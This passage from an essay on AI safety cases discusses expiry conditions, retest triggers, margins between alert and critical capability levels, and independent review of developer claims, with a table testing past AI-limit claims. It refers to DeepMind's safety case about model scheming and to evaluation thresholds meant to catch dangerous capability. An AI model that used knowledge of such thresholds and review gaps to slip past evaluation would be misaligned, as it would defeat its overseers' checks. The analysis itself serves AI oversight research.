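The reviewers of DeepMind's case also wanted it to explain what observed behavior would invalidate it. For example, a developer might write before release that it will withdraw its claim if any tester, inside or outside the company, gets the model through one of five named test networks without hints. The developer then can't easily dismiss such a success as an exception.

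Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a fairly good example because it includes a specific number, so outsiders could argue with the company about whether it had crossed the line. But Anthropic didn't say how it would treat an estimate whose range included that number, as METR's did. A developer should also state how much doubt is enough to require action. Under the rule "We will act once we can't rule out a doubling," METR's estimate would clearly have required it.

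A developer can still change the condition. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. It publishes marked-up copies showing the changes, but a developer could still use a new threshold to save an old claim. A simple remedy would be to judge each claim by the wording in force when the company made it, and to apply new wording only to later models.

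### When to test again

An expiry condition can be a date or an event. In its first safety framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind used both. It aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains. An event trigger is useful when a developer makes a sudden jump, while a date is better for gains the developer can't see, such as tools that other people build around its model.

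Early-warning thresholds connect the margin to the date of the next test. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its reviewers describe it, assumes that if a model stays below the alert level, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. For that to be safe, the gap between the two levels has to satisfy:

gap in doublings ≥ (months between tests ÷ doubling time) + allowance for weak elicitation

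With four months between tests, a doubling time of 3.6 months and an allowance of one doubling, the gap has to be at least 2.1 doublings. The alert should therefore come when the model can do tasks a little under a quarter as long as the dangerous ones. If progress speeds up, the developer has to test more often or set the alert lower.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers build updates into the safety case. As Lee and colleagues describe the system, it links each claim to live measurements called safety performance indicators and partly automates revisions. One indicator might be the model's best published score on a hacking test. If the score rises above a set level, the developer has to review every claim that depends on it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case about cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues extend it by setting out which claims and evidence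 change over time and what should trigger an update. They point out that aircraft makers freeze software after certification, while AI developers keep retraining models and giving them new tools.

Indicators track only what somebody thought to measure, so they wouldn't have helped with the faulty premise in DeepMind's scheming case. The software might also keep putting new numbers into a bad argument. Safety engineers call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could produce such cases. They want developers to start the case early enough to change what engineers build.

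An expiry condition is also little use for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it.

### Independent review

Outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to want a model released, and they can question the theory as well as the scores. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case recommends that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they see the developer's own assessment, so that it doesn't influence them.

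Time is a serious problem. That team needed three months for one round of comments. If the margin is 7.2 months, a similar review would leave 4.2 months, and measuring a model's time horizon takes METR at least another week or two. Closer contact with DeepMind might have helped, because the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. They leave open whether a full review could be much faster.

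The other problem is that readers can't see all the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on research acceleration because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them. They have to trust METR's judgement, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

Anthropic's August risk report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude might well find mistakes, but its review isn't independent, since the assessment is about Claude models.

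### Would these criteria have exposed earlier mistakes?

The table applies the criteria to Dreyfus's claim about chess, Minsky and Papert's "sterile" judgement, and Anthropic's August 2026 claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic had largely backed away from that claim by November, though it didn't formally withdraw it. "Yes" means the criterion would have given people a specific reason for doubt before the claim failed. None of the three claims relied on limits outside the machine, so the table leaves that criterion out.

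| Criterion | Dreyfus, 1965 | "Sterile", 1969 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named system and period | Yes: it covered every digital computer, with no end date | Yes: it covered every many-layered network, with no end date | No: it covered particular models at a stated date |
| Safety margin | Yes: it made no allowance for much faster computers | No: nobody could measure the distance to an undiscovered training method | Yes: models were close to the maximum score on the company's task-based tests |
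| Necessary skill | Yes: nobody had shown that chess requires human-like awareness | No: researchers really did lack a way to train such networks | No: the claim concerned the pace of research, not one skill |
| Refuting result named in advance | Yes: "to only a small extent" doesn't specify one | Partly: they invited a refutation without saying what would count | Partly: it had a number, but no rule for uncertain estimates |
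| Retesting | Yes: Mac Hack would have prompted a review in 1967 | No: any retest before 1985 would have supported it | Yes: METR's October estimate was right at the threshold |
| Independent review | Yes: Papert, 1968 | Yes: Block, 1970 | Barely: METR published its doubts in the week of Anthropic's own warning |

Dreyfus's claim would have failed every one of the criteria. The "sterile" judgement is more worrying because it would have passed most of them for sixteen years. No test of existing networks could have revealed a training method that nobody had found. New methods caused half of the ten failures among the ceiling claims. A safety case can largely avoid this problem by covering only a named model, since a new training method usually means a new model. Anthropic's claim was already limited in this way, but it was weak because it had no margin.

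It is easy to make a checklist look good in hindsight, and these three claims were chosen because they went wrong. A fair test would also include claims that held up, such as the parity theorem in *Perceptrons*. The theorem passes easily because it specifies exactly which networks it covers and no amount of training can change the result. But few inability arguments come with a proof, and a strict checklist will reject some true ones. For example, a model one doubling below the danger level cannot do the dangerous task, but the allowance for weak elicitation would use up its developer's entire margin.
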